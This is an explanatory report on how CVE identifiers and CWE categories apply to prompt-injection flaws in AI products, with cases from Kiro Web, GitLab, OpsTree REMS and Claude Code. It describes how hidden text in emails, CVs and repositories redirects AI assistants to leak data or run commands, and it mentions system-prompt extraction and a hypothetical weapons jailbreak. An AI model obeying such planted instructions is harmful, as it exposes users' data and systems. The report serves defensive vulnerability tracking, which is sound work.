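# CVE Assignment and Security Advisories for Injection Flaws in AI Products

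## How vulnerability tracking works and where AI products fit

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a worldwide public register of security flaws in software, hardware and online services. Each flaw has its own number, such as CVE-2026-136267, so that vendors, researchers and customers can be sure they mean the same one. The CVE Program, a voluntary international effort, maintains the register with US government funding, and the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, acts as its secretariat. The register is growing fast. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reported more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, but by 18 November Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, was reporting a total above 100,000.

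Some of those entries now concern AI products such as email assistants and coding tools. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, a web page or a code repository, and an AI product that reads the content may carry them out. These flaws fit the register awkwardly, partly because of how language models work and partly because the register's procedures, for historical reasons, assume software that customers install and patch themselves.

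### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise a supplier's email about a delivery date. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the sender has added a line telling any AI that reads the message to write its summary as a limerick. The worker can't see that line, and gets a limerick. The assistant treated the hidden line as an instruction, though nobody had broken into the worker's account or tampered with the assistant's code.

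This is indirect prompt injection, an attack in which an AI product follows instructions hidden in content it reads, as if the user or developer had given them. It is "indirect" because the attacker never has access to the AI system, only to something the system will later read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a higher-stakes example. A recruiter's tool scores CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the tool to approve it for interview.

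Current models can't reliably follow the user's instructions while treating everything else only as material to read, which would be the obvious remedy. A large language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), then repeatedly predicts the next token. Nothing in that process enforces a boundary between the instructions and the material to work on.

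Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the user's input, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. Developers can train a model to prioritise their own instructions, put markers around outside content, or try to detect attacks. These measures make attacks harder, but they try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks, and an attacker can reword a malicious instruction in endless ways.

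The article therefore advises assuming that an attacker will sometimes confuse the model, and limiting what the model can do when that happens. For instance, an assistant that reads email from strangers should only have access to tools that its owner would let a stranger use. A vendor who follows this advice fixes the product around the model, but the model remains as easy to confuse as before.

### From a report to a scanner alert

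Vulnerability tracking is easier to understand by starting with a flaw that doesn't involve AI, such as one in a document reader installed on thousands of office computers. A researcher discovers that a malformed file can make the program write outside its allotted memory, which lets the file's creator run code on the user's computer. The researcher tells the vendor privately, and they agree to keep the flaw secret while the vendor prepares a fix.

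The vendor is probably a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the CVE Program has authorised to assign CVE IDs and publish records within a stated scope, which for a vendor is usually its own products. Research groups, open-source foundations, bug bounty companies and national response teams can also be CNAs, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Once the vendor has confirmed the flaw, it reserves a CVE ID, which at this stage has no public details attached. The CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags* lists three states for a CVE record: "reserved", "published" and "rejected".

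On the agreed day, the vendor releases the patch and a security advisory, which is its own public notice of the flaw, the affected versions and what customers should do. It also publishes the CVE record, which names at least one affected product, describes the flaw and links to a public page about it, usually the advisory. Under the current rules, a CNA should publish the record within 24 hours of making the ID public, and must do so within 72 hours.

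A record must also state the type or cause of the flaw. The vendor normally picks an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types. The document reader's flaw would be CWE-787, "out-of-bounds write". The catalogue also has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, but according to its mapping guidance, some cases of indirect prompt injection may belong under a different weakness.

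Most vendors add a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether a user has to do something first. The string of answers is called the vector, and a standard method turns it into a base score between 0 and 10.

The record then passes to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST. The NVD lists every CVE and adds details to some of them, chiefly severity scores and lists of affected products. It used to aim to add these details to every CVE, but submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and its staff could not keep up even though they worked through nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to CVEs that meet certain criteria and has stopped routinely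 adding its own score where the CNA has supplied one (NIST, 2026). The vendor's own score may therefore be the only one in the database, which matters when judging how the vendor handled a flaw.

In the last step, the customer's vulnerability scanner lists the software on each machine and compares the version numbers with the affected versions in the public data. If a laptop has an old copy of the document reader, the scanner raises an alert, an administrator installs the patch, and the alert clears. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) describes the NVD as a source for automated scanners, compliance frameworks and risk assessments. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which lists flaws that attackers are already using, and a flaw must have a CVE ID to be included.

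### Hosted services and installed products

In vulnerability tracking, a scanner relies on having a version number to check. Software installed on a customer's machine or build system stays vulnerable until somebody updates it. A hosted service runs on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can fix it overnight without the customer installing anything or even noticing. Comparing versions shows which customers are exposed through an installed package, but the IETF's *CRIT* (2026), a draft specification for describing cloud vulnerabilities, points out that cloud resources have no equivalent comparison. Exposure in the cloud can depend on when the customer set up the resource, how the provider's fix spreads, and whether the customer still has to act.

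CVE-2026-136267, the number quoted at the start, identifies a flaw in Amazon's Kiro Web, a hosted service that gives subscribers a development environment with an AI agent working in it. The record is filed under the Common Weakness Enumeration entry for prompts. An attacker could run commands in a subscriber's environment if the agent was using certain models and repeated the attacker's specially prepared content back to the user. Amazon gave the flaw a base score of 8.8 under CVSS version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 4.0, both rated "high".

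The Kiro Web record lists dates, 18 May to 30 October 2026, where a record for the document reader would list version numbers. A scanner on a customer's laptop could not use those dates. Amazon reserved the ID on 24 November and published the record the next day, almost four weeks after the affected period ended, with the note "No customer action is required."

Many AI products combine software that customers install with services that the vendor hosts. A coding assistant, for example, may consist of a program on a developer's laptop and a model on the vendor's servers. Every customer needs an update if the flaw is in the program, but the vendor can fix a flaw in the server without them. A record for such a product therefore has to state which part was at fault, since the product's name doesn't show which one it was.

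### A flaw in a product and the behaviour of a model

The limerick was unwanted but harmless, and it would be odd to enter it in a register of security flaws. But if the same assistant had permission to search the worker's mailbox and send messages, a hidden instruction in the supplier's email could make it find last month's contracts and forward them to an outside address. The model and the trick would be the same, but confidential documents would leave the company.

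The assistant now has an injection flaw, which is a weakness in a particular AI product that lets indirect prompt injection cause a security harm, such as leaked data or code execution. The vendor can fix it without changing the model, for example by making the assistant ask the user before it sends anything. Microsoft (2023) also separated injection from security harm when it added AI categories to its vulnerability classification, under which an attacker who only gets text into a prompt has not yet shown a security flaw. The CVE Program's working group on AI similarly reports in the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves.

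NVIDIA makes a more general version of the argument. It says that when an outsider copies a model's behaviour by sending it huge numbers of queries, the model is working normally, and the weakness lies in the application that allowed unlimited queries or returned too much detail. NVIDIA admits one grey area, deliberate poisoning of the training data, which can plant a reproducible fault in a specific model. The company publishes models, so it has an interest in keeping them from being assigned CVE IDs, but the working group's view suggests that the argument isn't merely self-serving.

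This position is in some tension with the National Cyber Security Centre article, which traces the whole problem to the way models process text. I think the two are compatible only because they answer different questions.

The model is what makes an AI product susceptible to injection, but the harm depends on what the product lets the model reach. A vulnerability register lists products and the harm an attacker can do through them, rather than the model's susceptibility. Rude answers and invented facts mostly fall outside it because they are faults of behaviour that gain an attacker nothing.

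### The convention before 2024

For most of its history, the CVE register excluded flaws in hosted services. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* says that cloud providers customarily did not disclose vulnerabilities they had found and fixed in their own services unless customers had to act. They reasoned that customers with no update to install needed no further information to stay safe.

The register's rules supported the custom. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v3.0*, which took effect on 5 March 2020 (*CNA Rules, Version 3.0 Now in Effect*, 2020), were based on the idea that a CVE ID exists to help two or more parties communicate about a vulnerability, and that nobody should assign one where it wouldn't serve that purpose. Under two provisions on hosted services, a vendor could assign an ID to a flaw in its own service if fixing it required action by customers or peers, but other CNAs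 could not assign one to somebody else's service at all.

These provisions made no difference to a flaw in the document reader, but they mattered a great deal for a hosted assistant. Suppose a researcher had shown in 2023 that a hidden line in an email could make such an assistant forward contracts to a stranger. The vendor would have changed the assistant on its own servers, perhaps within days. Because customers had nothing left to do, the provision for vendors did not cover the flaw, and the provision for outsiders barred anyone else from assigning an ID. The researcher could still publish a blog post, but there would be no CVE record, no entry in the NVD and no place in CISA's catalogue even if attackers had used the trick. Vendors can usually repair hosted assistants this way, so most injection flaws in them would have gone unrecorded, except where customers had to act, for example by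 changing a setting or replacing a leaked password.

The Kiro Web flaw would have failed the same test, because Amazon fixed it without any action by customers. Yet its record is still useful, because it gives a period of more than five months in which an outsider could have run commands in a subscriber's environment. Subscribers might want to search their logs for those dates. The old reasoning covered only what customers had to do to be safe from then on, so it left out this kind of check.

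The CVE Program replaced its old rules on 8 August 2024 with a version that, according to its notice, covers cloud and AI products in the same way as other technology. Microsoft had already promised CVE IDs for critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers did not need to act. But in March 2026 the Atlantic Council found that cloud providers still did not comprehensively disclose flaws they could fix without their customers' help.

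## Deciding whether an injection flaw qualifies for a CVE

Since August 2024, the CNA Rules have barred vendors and other CNAs from refusing a CVE ID solely because a product uses AI. The CVE Program said when it announced the change that "nothing is automatically out of bounds", but not every AI flaw qualifies. Version 4.2.0 of the rules doesn't address prompt injection specifically, so anyone assessing an injection flaw has to apply the general rules that the Program wrote for all kinds of software.

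### An ordered test

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its definition also takes in conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, whether or not the vendor ever wrote that policy down. Several separate rules refine the definition, and for an injection flaw it helps to apply them in this order:

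1. Is there a weakness in a particular product? "Language models confuse instructions with data" describes a technology, so there is nothing to record until the confusion causes a weakness in something with a name and a supplier. Rule 4.2.10 also advises against IDs for products that were never publicly available, such as a chatbot that a bank built for its own staff.
2. Does exploiting the weakness have a security impact? Rule 4.1.2 gives increased access for the attacker and decreased availability of the target as examples. The limerick in the email summary fails here, and the forwarded contracts pass.
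3. Does the harm depend on a setting? Under rule 4.1.3, insecure defaults should count as vulnerabilities, but well-documented changes that an authorised user makes should not.
4. Has the attacker done anything beyond getting past a detector? If not, rule 4.1.6 normally rules the finding out.
5. Is the type of technology the only objection left? Rule 4.2.3 forbids a CNA to decide on that basis alone.
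6. Is the answer still unclear after a reasonable effort? Rule 4.4.3 then advises assigning an ID, so that people at least have a name for the "Vulnerability-like" issue they are discussing.

Only the fifth of these uses "must not". The others use "should" or "should not", which the Program defines as recommendations. A vendor therefore breaks a rule if it rejects a report solely because "this is an AI issue", but not necessarily if it rejects a borderline report for another reason.

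The test doesn't consider whether a flaw is minor or whether anyone knows how to fix it, though people commonly object to assigning an ID on these grounds. Under pilot guidance from the CVE Program, a public disclosure that meets the criteria should receive an ID whatever its severity. Rule 4.2.7 advises assigning an ID whether or not a fix exists. If the vendor has already decided that its own product has a vulnerability, rule 4.1.1 advises other CNAs to agree.

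A flaw that passes still needs reasonable evidence and a CNA whose scope covers it, and someone must have disclosed it publicly or be expected to.

### Insecure defaults

AI agents make the question about settings harder because so much of their safety depends on how often they ask for confirmation. Suppose a coding agent that can run commands on a developer's laptop ships with confirmation turned off, and its maker mentions this only in a footnote. A hidden instruction in a repository then makes the agent run an attacker's command. The CVE Program advises CNAs to treat a default as a vulnerability if it causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, or if it enables direct exploitation, and this default does both.

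If confirmation was on by default and the developer switched it off after reading a clear warning, a CNA should not treat that choice as a vulnerability in the agent, even though the attack is identical.

Vendors have some discretion between these cases, because a CNA may decide that a "consistently well-documented and widely-known" default is not a vulnerability. The default must be both, and although a vendor can document it on the day of release, it's hard to see how the default of a three-month-old agent could be widely known.

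Under the same rule, if a vendor changes a default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should accept that the vulnerability existed. Researchers may therefore find useful evidence in release notes, such as a line that the agent "now asks before running commands". The Program expanded its guidance on defaults in version 4.2.0 and warns that decisions about them may attract more disputes than others.

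### Evading a filter and leaking the data behind it

Many AI products screen incoming content with a detector, often a second model trained to recognise hidden instructions. Researchers regularly find wording that it misses. Under rule 4.1.6, a CNA should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. (An exploit mitigation is a measure that makes existing flaws harder to use without removing them.)

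Malware scanners show why such a rule is needed. Every scanner misses some malware, and buyers know this. If each miss counted as a vulnerability, the register would fill with entries that record only that detectors are imperfect. The problem would be worse for injection filters, since each rewording of an instruction could count as another "bypass".

The rule has two exceptions. The first is a technique that is fundamentally ineffective, which might describe a filter that looks only for a single English phrase. The second is a specific vulnerability in how the vendor implemented the technique. For example, a filter might crash on a malformed character and then let the whole email through unchecked. The vendor can fix this like any other bug, and it has little to do with how hard it is to recognise an attack.

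Rule 4.1.6 is easy to misapply when the bypass is only the start of an attack. In the supplier's email example, the filter misses the hidden line, and the assistant then searches the mailbox and sends contracts to a stranger. The vendor can fairly cite the rule for the filter's failure, but not for the assistant's permission to send confidential documents outside the company without approval.

A practical check is to imagine the product without its filter. The flaw qualifies if the contracts would still leave the company, but not if the only remaining effect is that the model reads text the filter was meant to block. Researchers can improve their chances by building the report around the leak, since a report titled "Bypass of the injection filter" is more likely to be refused than one that presents the same facts as a leak.

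It also matters whether people expect a defence to fail sometimes. They don't expect a permission check to fail. If an assistant is supposed to ask before sending any email, and a hidden instruction makes it send one without asking, the attacker has broken an access control, and the vendor can't rely on rule 4.1.6. A line in the developer's instructions telling the model to ignore commands in emails is closer to a filter, because it works only when the model follows it.

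The Program changed this rule in version 4.2.0 and describes the change as a clarification. It does not apply rule changes retroactively, so the new wording is not grounds for reopening an ID that a CNA assigned before 25 August 2026.

### The AI Working Group and its playbook

General rules leave a lot to judgment, and the CVE Program has known for years that AI would need something more specific. At a July 2023 Board meeting, someone asked whether the next revision of the CNA Rules could cover AI. The answer was no, because the Program needed more time to address AI properly (CVE Program, 2023).

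In June 2024, after a session on AI at the VulnCon conference, the CVE Board (2024) discussed setting up a temporary working group. By 21 August the group was meeting regularly, but the Board had not voted on it or seen a charter, and asked for both. The group had four topics. It considered ordinary flaws in AI tools straightforward. It was less sure whether a CVE could be assigned for poor output, or for poor results from using a model outside the field it was trained for. It also did not know how to record versions of a service that changes every day. Prompt injection was not a separate topic.

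The group grew to 30 members by December 2024 and prepared a survey on what is "CVE-able" in AI. One CVE Board member pressed for guidance soon, worried that outside organisations would otherwise settle the scope of AI CVEs. In January 2025 the group was drafting a document for the Board. Once there was consensus, the document would guide what the CVE Program told CNAs. According to the CVE Program, it had become an "AI Playbook" by the end of April, with a first draft due for review on 12 May alongside a proposal to add AI tags to records.

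The Board heard about the draft playbook on 1 October 2025. It was meant to clarify for organisations releasing AI products when flaws in those products should receive CVE IDs. According to the CVE Program, it focused on prompt injection and on model deserialisation bugs, in which loading a saved model file can run an attacker's code. The Board discussed the need for precise guidance separating vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. It had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

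The group does not appear to have published the playbook in either form. The October minutes seem to be the last public mention of it, so its criteria for prompt injection remain unknown. The best evidence is second-hand. In *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post for the security company Zafran, Keller reports the group's early conclusion that injection cases that amount to evading detection generally do not qualify for a CVE, but those that expose personal data or produce another classic security weakness can. This agrees with the reading of rule 4.1.6 given above, but a vendor's summary of a group's early view is weak grounds for refusing a CVE.

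It is unclear why the playbook stalled. According to the CVE Program, the Board referred a different problem to the group in late October 2025: the growing number of low-quality vulnerability reports, some of them AI-assisted. Two weeks later the CVE Program noted that working groups were not consistently submitting updates. Its July 2026 forum on AI, for which more than 700 people registered, was about using AI to find vulnerabilities, not about flaws in AI itself (CVE Program, 2026).

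Existing guidance still doesn't clearly cover injection flaws in AI products. In January 2026 the CVE Board reviewed a dispute in which a vendor had not initially regarded a reported issue as a vulnerability. Some participants observed that such decisions are especially ambiguous when guidance doesn't clearly cover the case. The CVE Program kept the parties anonymous and did not say whether the dispute involved AI.

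### Whether a model can have a CVE

The working group's view is that most issues arise in applications, which leaves open how to handle the rest. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from September 2025, makes the fullest case against assigning CVE IDs to models. In this account, a model is a file of numbers that other software loads, and it computes an output from its parameters in the same way whether or not the prompt is hostile.

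NVIDIA compares this with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker uses carefully chosen queries to extract a database's contents one bit at a time. The database is working as designed. The application that exposed it to raw queries is at fault, so any CVE should be assigned to the application.

To decide whether a model should have a CVE ID, NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. It thinks the answer to both is almost always no. Every model is open to adversarial prompts, so an administrator could do nothing with an ID that recorded this about one model.

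The point about usefulness is strong, but the others are weaker. Under the CNA Rules, a flaw can qualify even if the product is "working as designed", since a product with an insecure default is also working as designed. The rules also do not require a flaw to be fixable, although NVIDIA's description of CVEs as tracking "discrete, fixable weaknesses" implies that they do. The SQL comparison slightly overstates what application developers can do, since they have no equivalent of parameterised queries for a model.

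Models also differ from one another. Amazon's record for the Kiro Web flaw, reproduced in the Common Weakness Enumeration listing, names five of the models that the attack worked with, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, and a user of Kiro Web would want to know that. The best reply to NVIDIA is therefore that a model can contribute something specific to a flaw, and this information would be lost under a rule that always disregards the model.

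Amazon named Kiro Web as the affected product, attributed the flaw to how it sanitised content, and mentioned the models in the description. This records the models without giving each one a CVE ID, and it is probably the right pattern for most injection flaws.

The CVE Program's rule 4.2.14 also fits the dispute, although it wasn't written with models in mind. It covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own ID. If there isn't, a single ID covers them all. Indirect prompt injection usually falls under the first case because applications can limit what the model can reach, so each application that fails to do so gets its own ID. A model backdoored through its training data may have no secure use, and NVIDIA concedes that a CVE might be warranted in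 that case.

### Choosing a weakness type

Once a flaw qualifies, the next decision is which CWE entry to put in its record. Four entries come up repeatedly for injection flaws.

| Entry | What it covers | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-74, injection | Outside input changes the meaning of something the product passes to another component | Only when nothing more specific does |
| CWE-77, command injection | Outside input changes a command that the product builds | The injected text ends up in a command |
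| CWE-1427, improper neutralisation of input for LLM prompting | The product builds prompts in a way that stops the model telling input from the developer's directives | The fault is in how the product assembles the prompt |
| CWE-1426, improper validation of generative AI output | The product uses a model's output without adequate checks | The fault is in what happens after the model answers |

CWE-1427 is a type of CWE-77, which is a type of CWE-74. CWE-1426 concerns output rather than input. A Cisco post on the first AI-related entries describes CWE-1426 and an AI example added to CWE-77 in 2024. Before CWE-1427 appeared later that year, analysts had to choose among the more general entries for a prompt injection flaw, so older records may not carry the specific label.

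The Common Weakness Enumeration cautions analysts considering CWE-1427, the apparent choice for indirect prompt injection, to make sure that the weakness is improper neutralisation while the product generates the prompt. If the main problem is that the product built its prompt from an untrustworthy third-party source, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", the root cause might be a different weakness. This also applies to jailbreaking.

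Two records from November 2026 illustrate the distinction. In the task manager Vikunja, a tool for coding agents copied project titles word for word into text that the agent treated as authoritative instructions, so anyone who could edit a title could give the agent orders. CWE-1427 exactly describes this fault in assembling the prompt. The other flaw was in a DeepSeek-Reasonix function that discovers documents for the agent's memory. VulDB, the vulnerability database that assigned the ID, listed CWE-1427 but added CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. The second entry gives developers a better idea of where to look.

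A good way to find the cause is to look at what the vendor changed or would have to change. If the email assistant now separates messages from instructions more carefully, CWE-1427 fits. If it now checks the links and commands that the model produces, CWE-1426 fits better. If it never checked whether it was allowed to send the contracts, the cause may be an access-control weakness unrelated to language models. A record can list more than one cause. Amazon, for example, filed Kiro Web under both CWE-1427 and CWE-78 (operating-system command injection). Since August 2026, a CNA that cannot yet determine the cause may leave it open at publication but must fill it in later.

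The CWE-1427 label is not fully reliable. One of the 32 records listed under it describes a flaw in how IBM i, an operating system, calls a library, and involves no language model. IBM may have meant CWE-427, "uncontrolled search path element", and typed an extra digit.

### GitLab's private issues

GitLab is a platform where teams store code and track bugs and tasks in entries called issues, which they can make private so that only certain people can read them. According to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CVE-2024-3303 is a flaw in GitLab's Enterprise Edition that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record appeared on 13 February 2025, under an earlier version of the rules, but the case is clear under the current test.

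The weakness is in a named product and affected versions from 16.0 up to the fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. It caused a loss of confidentiality and violated a policy that GitLab's software is supposed to enforce, because marking an issue "private" restricts who can read it. Nothing in the description suggests that the harm came from a user's unusual setting. It wouldn't matter if the attacker also had to evade a filter, since the private text was still disclosed. The use of AI is not a ground for refusing a CVE, and no doubt remains to be resolved under rule 4.4.3.

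Customers who ran GitLab on their own servers also had to install an update. This is a further reason to disclose, because rule 4.2.2.2 advises assigning an ID when people outside the vendor need to act or assess their risk. The record in GCVE, another vulnerability database, credits a researcher who reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty programme. It rates the attack's complexity as high, which affects the flaw's score but not whether it qualifies for a CVE.

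An outsider can be confident that the flaw deserved an ID but can't tell whether GitLab chose the right CWE. GitLab filed it under CWE-1427 but did not describe where the attacker put the instructions, and the references linked in the record require permission to open. The injection may have been direct or indirect.

### A jailbreak that only produces text

Suppose a user wraps a request for weapon-making instructions in a story, and a public chatbot provides them every time, even though its maker forbids such answers. This is a jailbreak, because the attacker is the user rather than someone who hid instructions in an email.

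The jailbreak affects a named product but fails the test's security impact requirement. The user gets text but no access to anyone's account or data, and the service still works for everyone else. Rule 4.1.6 also counts against it because it only bypasses an imperfect safeguard. NVIDIA reaches the same conclusion, classing jailbreak prompts among the adversarial inputs that applications have to detect or contain.

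Breaking a chatbot maker's explicit ban on weapons instructions doesn't meet the part of the vulnerability definition about violating an explicit policy, because the definition refers to a *security* policy. A security policy governs matters such as who can read or change what, while the ban is a content rule that limits what the chatbot will write. There is some reason to object to this distinction, since the forbidden text could do far more damage than a leaked GitLab issue, but the CVE register isn't designed to measure that kind of damage. Refusing an ID here doesn't breach the rule against deciding by technology, since the same reason would apply to a printed book.

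The flaw does qualify if the same story makes the chatbot reveal another customer's conversation or run commands on the maker's server, because either result has a security impact.

The record for OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, is a borderline case. A logged-in user could tell its assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the developer. The security company VulnCheck assigned a CVE ID in November 2026, noting that the leaked instructions could help an attacker write further injections. The leak is a real loss of confidentiality only if the prompt held something worth protecting. VulnCheck's decision is defensible, given the advice to assign when in doubt, but another CNA could reasonably have refused.

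Plain jailbreaks would need their own registry or a modified version of CVE. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* proposes a modified version, with only the changes its author considers necessary to reuse the CVE process for machine-learning flaws outside the classic definition of a vulnerability. The author calls the process untested.

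## Getting an identifier assigned and contesting the result

Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign a CVE ID. The CNA Rules give the first opportunity to the CNA with "the most appropriate scope", which is usually the vendor. The CVE Program calls this the right of first refusal. The vendor normally has the most to lose from a record but is the first to decide whether to create one, so a researcher may have to contest a refusal.

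### Finding the right CNA

The CVE Program's List of Partners gives each CNA's scope, public contact details and disclosure policy. Microsoft, Amazon and GitLab are CNAs for their own products, so a researcher who finds an injection flaw in one of these products reports it to the vendor. If the flaw is in a library that the product uses, and the library's supplier is a CNA, the vendor must let that supplier decide first whether to assign a CVE ID.

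Other vendors get their IDs through GitHub, a code-hosting company and CNA. GitHub assigned Anthropic an ID for a flaw in Claude Code, its command-line coding agent. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026) describes how a command for copying Claude's response wrote it to a file that every user of the same computer could read. OSV's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026) links to an advisory in Anthropic's GitHub repository. GitHub also assigned IDs for flaws in the code editor Cursor in 2025.

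Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, a month after that record appeared. Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, gives Anthropic's scope as flaws in software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. The article appears to be machine-written, so the scope's exact wording is worth checking in the List of Partners. If the article is right, Anthropic now has first refusal over its hosted services as well as Claude Code.

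That scope doesn't cover flaws that Anthropic's models find in other companies' software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a separate role for AI labs that want to assign IDs to such findings. A participating lab cannot assign an ID if the supplier is a CNA. If the supplier isn't one, the lab must wait 72 hours in case the supplier gets an ID elsewhere.

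A vendor can also lose its right of first refusal. Since August 2026, every CNA has had to offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict assigning the ID or publishing its record. A vendor that accepts reports only through a bug bounty programme with a strict confidentiality clause could fail this requirement. If it does, it "effectively waives" its right, and the researcher can go to another CNA.

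### What happens after a refusal

If the maker of the email assistant that forwards contracts to strangers is a CNA and refuses to assign a CVE ID, the researcher's options depend on whether the flaw is already public.

Rule 4.2.1.3 applies when the vendor does not assign an ID. If the vendor believes there is no vulnerability, the researcher must open a dispute. If the vendor accepts that there is one but chooses not to assign an ID, no dispute is necessary. The researcher can ask a CNA of last resort to assign it, or assign it directly if they work for a CNA with suitable scope. The rule sets no deadline, and a CNA only has to answer requests "in a timely manner".

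If the flaw is public, rule 4.2.1.2 gives the vendor 72 hours to respond. If the vendor refuses or stays silent, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. The same happens if the vendor has announced in advance that it won't assign an ID, as it might for flaws in its hosted services. The Root must then decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct a CNA of last resort or another suitable CNA to assign an ID, no later than 72 hours after the Root learned of the refusal.

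This gives researchers an awkward incentive to publish, because they get a deadline only by doing so. Publishing does little harm if the flaw is in a hosted assistant and the vendor has already fixed it, but it would be hard to justify publishing a flaw in an unpatched coding tool on thousands of laptops just to get a deadline.

The Root's 72-hour deadline for assigning an ID may also start later than the rule says. According to the CVE Program, the CVE Board said while discussing a dispute in January 2026 that the 72 hours should start only once someone has determined that there is a vulnerability. The rule counts from the refusal, and the revision history for version 4.2.0 lists no change to it. A difficult case is therefore likely to take longer than three days.

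The vendor in that dispute initially saw no vulnerability, so a second CNA took the researcher's case to MITRE, which is also a top-level Root. MITRE put the two CNAs in contact, and after a request for more time, the second CNA eventually published the record. The vendor's refusal was not final, but the researcher had another CNA arguing for them, which many researchers won't have.

### The CNA of last resort

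MITRE also runs a CNA of last resort. MITRE (2026) says it typically assigns an ID when the supplier has no CNA, or after a valid dispute over another CNA's decision. If the supplier isn't a CNA, MITRE prefers that the supplier request the ID, but it will accept a request from the researcher if the supplier is unwilling or can't be reached.

The researcher requesting an identifier has to identify the affected product, categorise the flaw and state a good-faith belief that it is unique and valid under the CNA Rules. MITRE doesn't coordinate between the researcher and the supplier. It also won't publish a record until the flaw is public, so the researcher needs a public write-up, such as a blog post, for the record to link to. MITRE tends to prioritise covering more flaws over adding a CVSS score and weakness type to each one, so customers may learn how serious the flaw is from the researcher's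 write-up.

When a researcher wins a dispute, MITRE handles the case as an ordinary request and prioritises it among its other pending submissions, which is hard to reconcile with a 72-hour limit. MITRE says such cases are common when a CNA has a "bug bar", meaning that it assigns IDs only to flaws above a certain level of risk.

### Disputed and rejected records

People can also contest a record after a CNA has published it. According to MITRE, disputes at this stage are more common than before publication. The CVE Program's dispute policy (2022) routes an objection first to the CNA whose scope covers the record, then up through the Roots. Under the current CNA Rules, CNAs should try to settle the matter with the people involved before starting the formal procedure.

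A contested record may receive a "disputed" tag, either temporarily or indefinitely. The record stays published with its description and score, and the CNA must add an explanation. The CNA can instead reject the record, for example because there was no vulnerability or the flaw already had an ID. The number then remains in the register, but a reason for the rejection replaces the description.

Both outcomes are rare. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), CVE Board member Tod Beardsley counted about 40,000 records with 2025 numbers. As of 7 January 2026, 120 of them carried the disputed tag. CNAs had rejected 85 records after publication and another 18 after a dispute. Beardsley concludes that the tag does not mean a record will be rejected, but the figures vary by year. Among records with 2024 numbers, 105 were still disputed and CNAs had rejected 82 after a dispute.

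### Three records for Claude Code

In April 2026 the security company VulnCheck published three CVE records for Claude Code and a related developer kit. They concern command injection rather than prompt injection, because the attacks don't require tricking the model. But they raise a question that often comes up with prompt injection. If a tool uses the user's authority to act on text from a stranger's repository, is that a flaw or something the user agreed to?

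Phoenix Security, a company that sells vulnerability management software, found the problems after Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's source code on 31 March. Its *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* (2026) describes using AI models to narrow more than 100 automated findings to eight worth testing. The company reported three to Anthropic within hours. On 3 April Anthropic closed the reports behind CVE-2026-35020 and CVE-2026-35022 as "Informative". VulnCheck published all three CVE records on 6 April.

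A week later, CVE-2026-35021 and CVE-2026-35022 had been tagged as disputed (CVE Program, *CVE-2026-35021*, 2026; change history in CVEFeed, *CVE-2026-35022*, 2026). On 29 May, VulnCheck rejected both, along with CVE-2026-35020. Its reasons appear in Tenable's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026), Arawa's *CVE-2026-35021* (2026) and the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026).

| Record | What the attacker supplies | CVSS 3.1 score | VulnCheck's reason for rejection |
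|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35020 | An environment variable, a setting that programs inherit from the system around them | 8.4 | An attacker with that control could already, in effect, run code |
| CVE-2026-35021 | The path of a file that the tool opens in an editor | 7.8 | Normal use of Claude Code can't trigger the code |
| CVE-2026-35022 | A setting containing a command that fetches login credentials | 9.8 | The help text documents the behaviour and warns users about it |

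CVE-2026-35022 is the closest to an injection flaw. Claude Code normally asks whether the user trusts a directory, but its -p option, used for automated tasks, skips this question. In Phoenix Security's main scenario, a build system uses this option to review code changes from outsiders. An outsider submits a change with a settings file, and Claude Code runs the command in that file, exposing the build system's passwords and keys.

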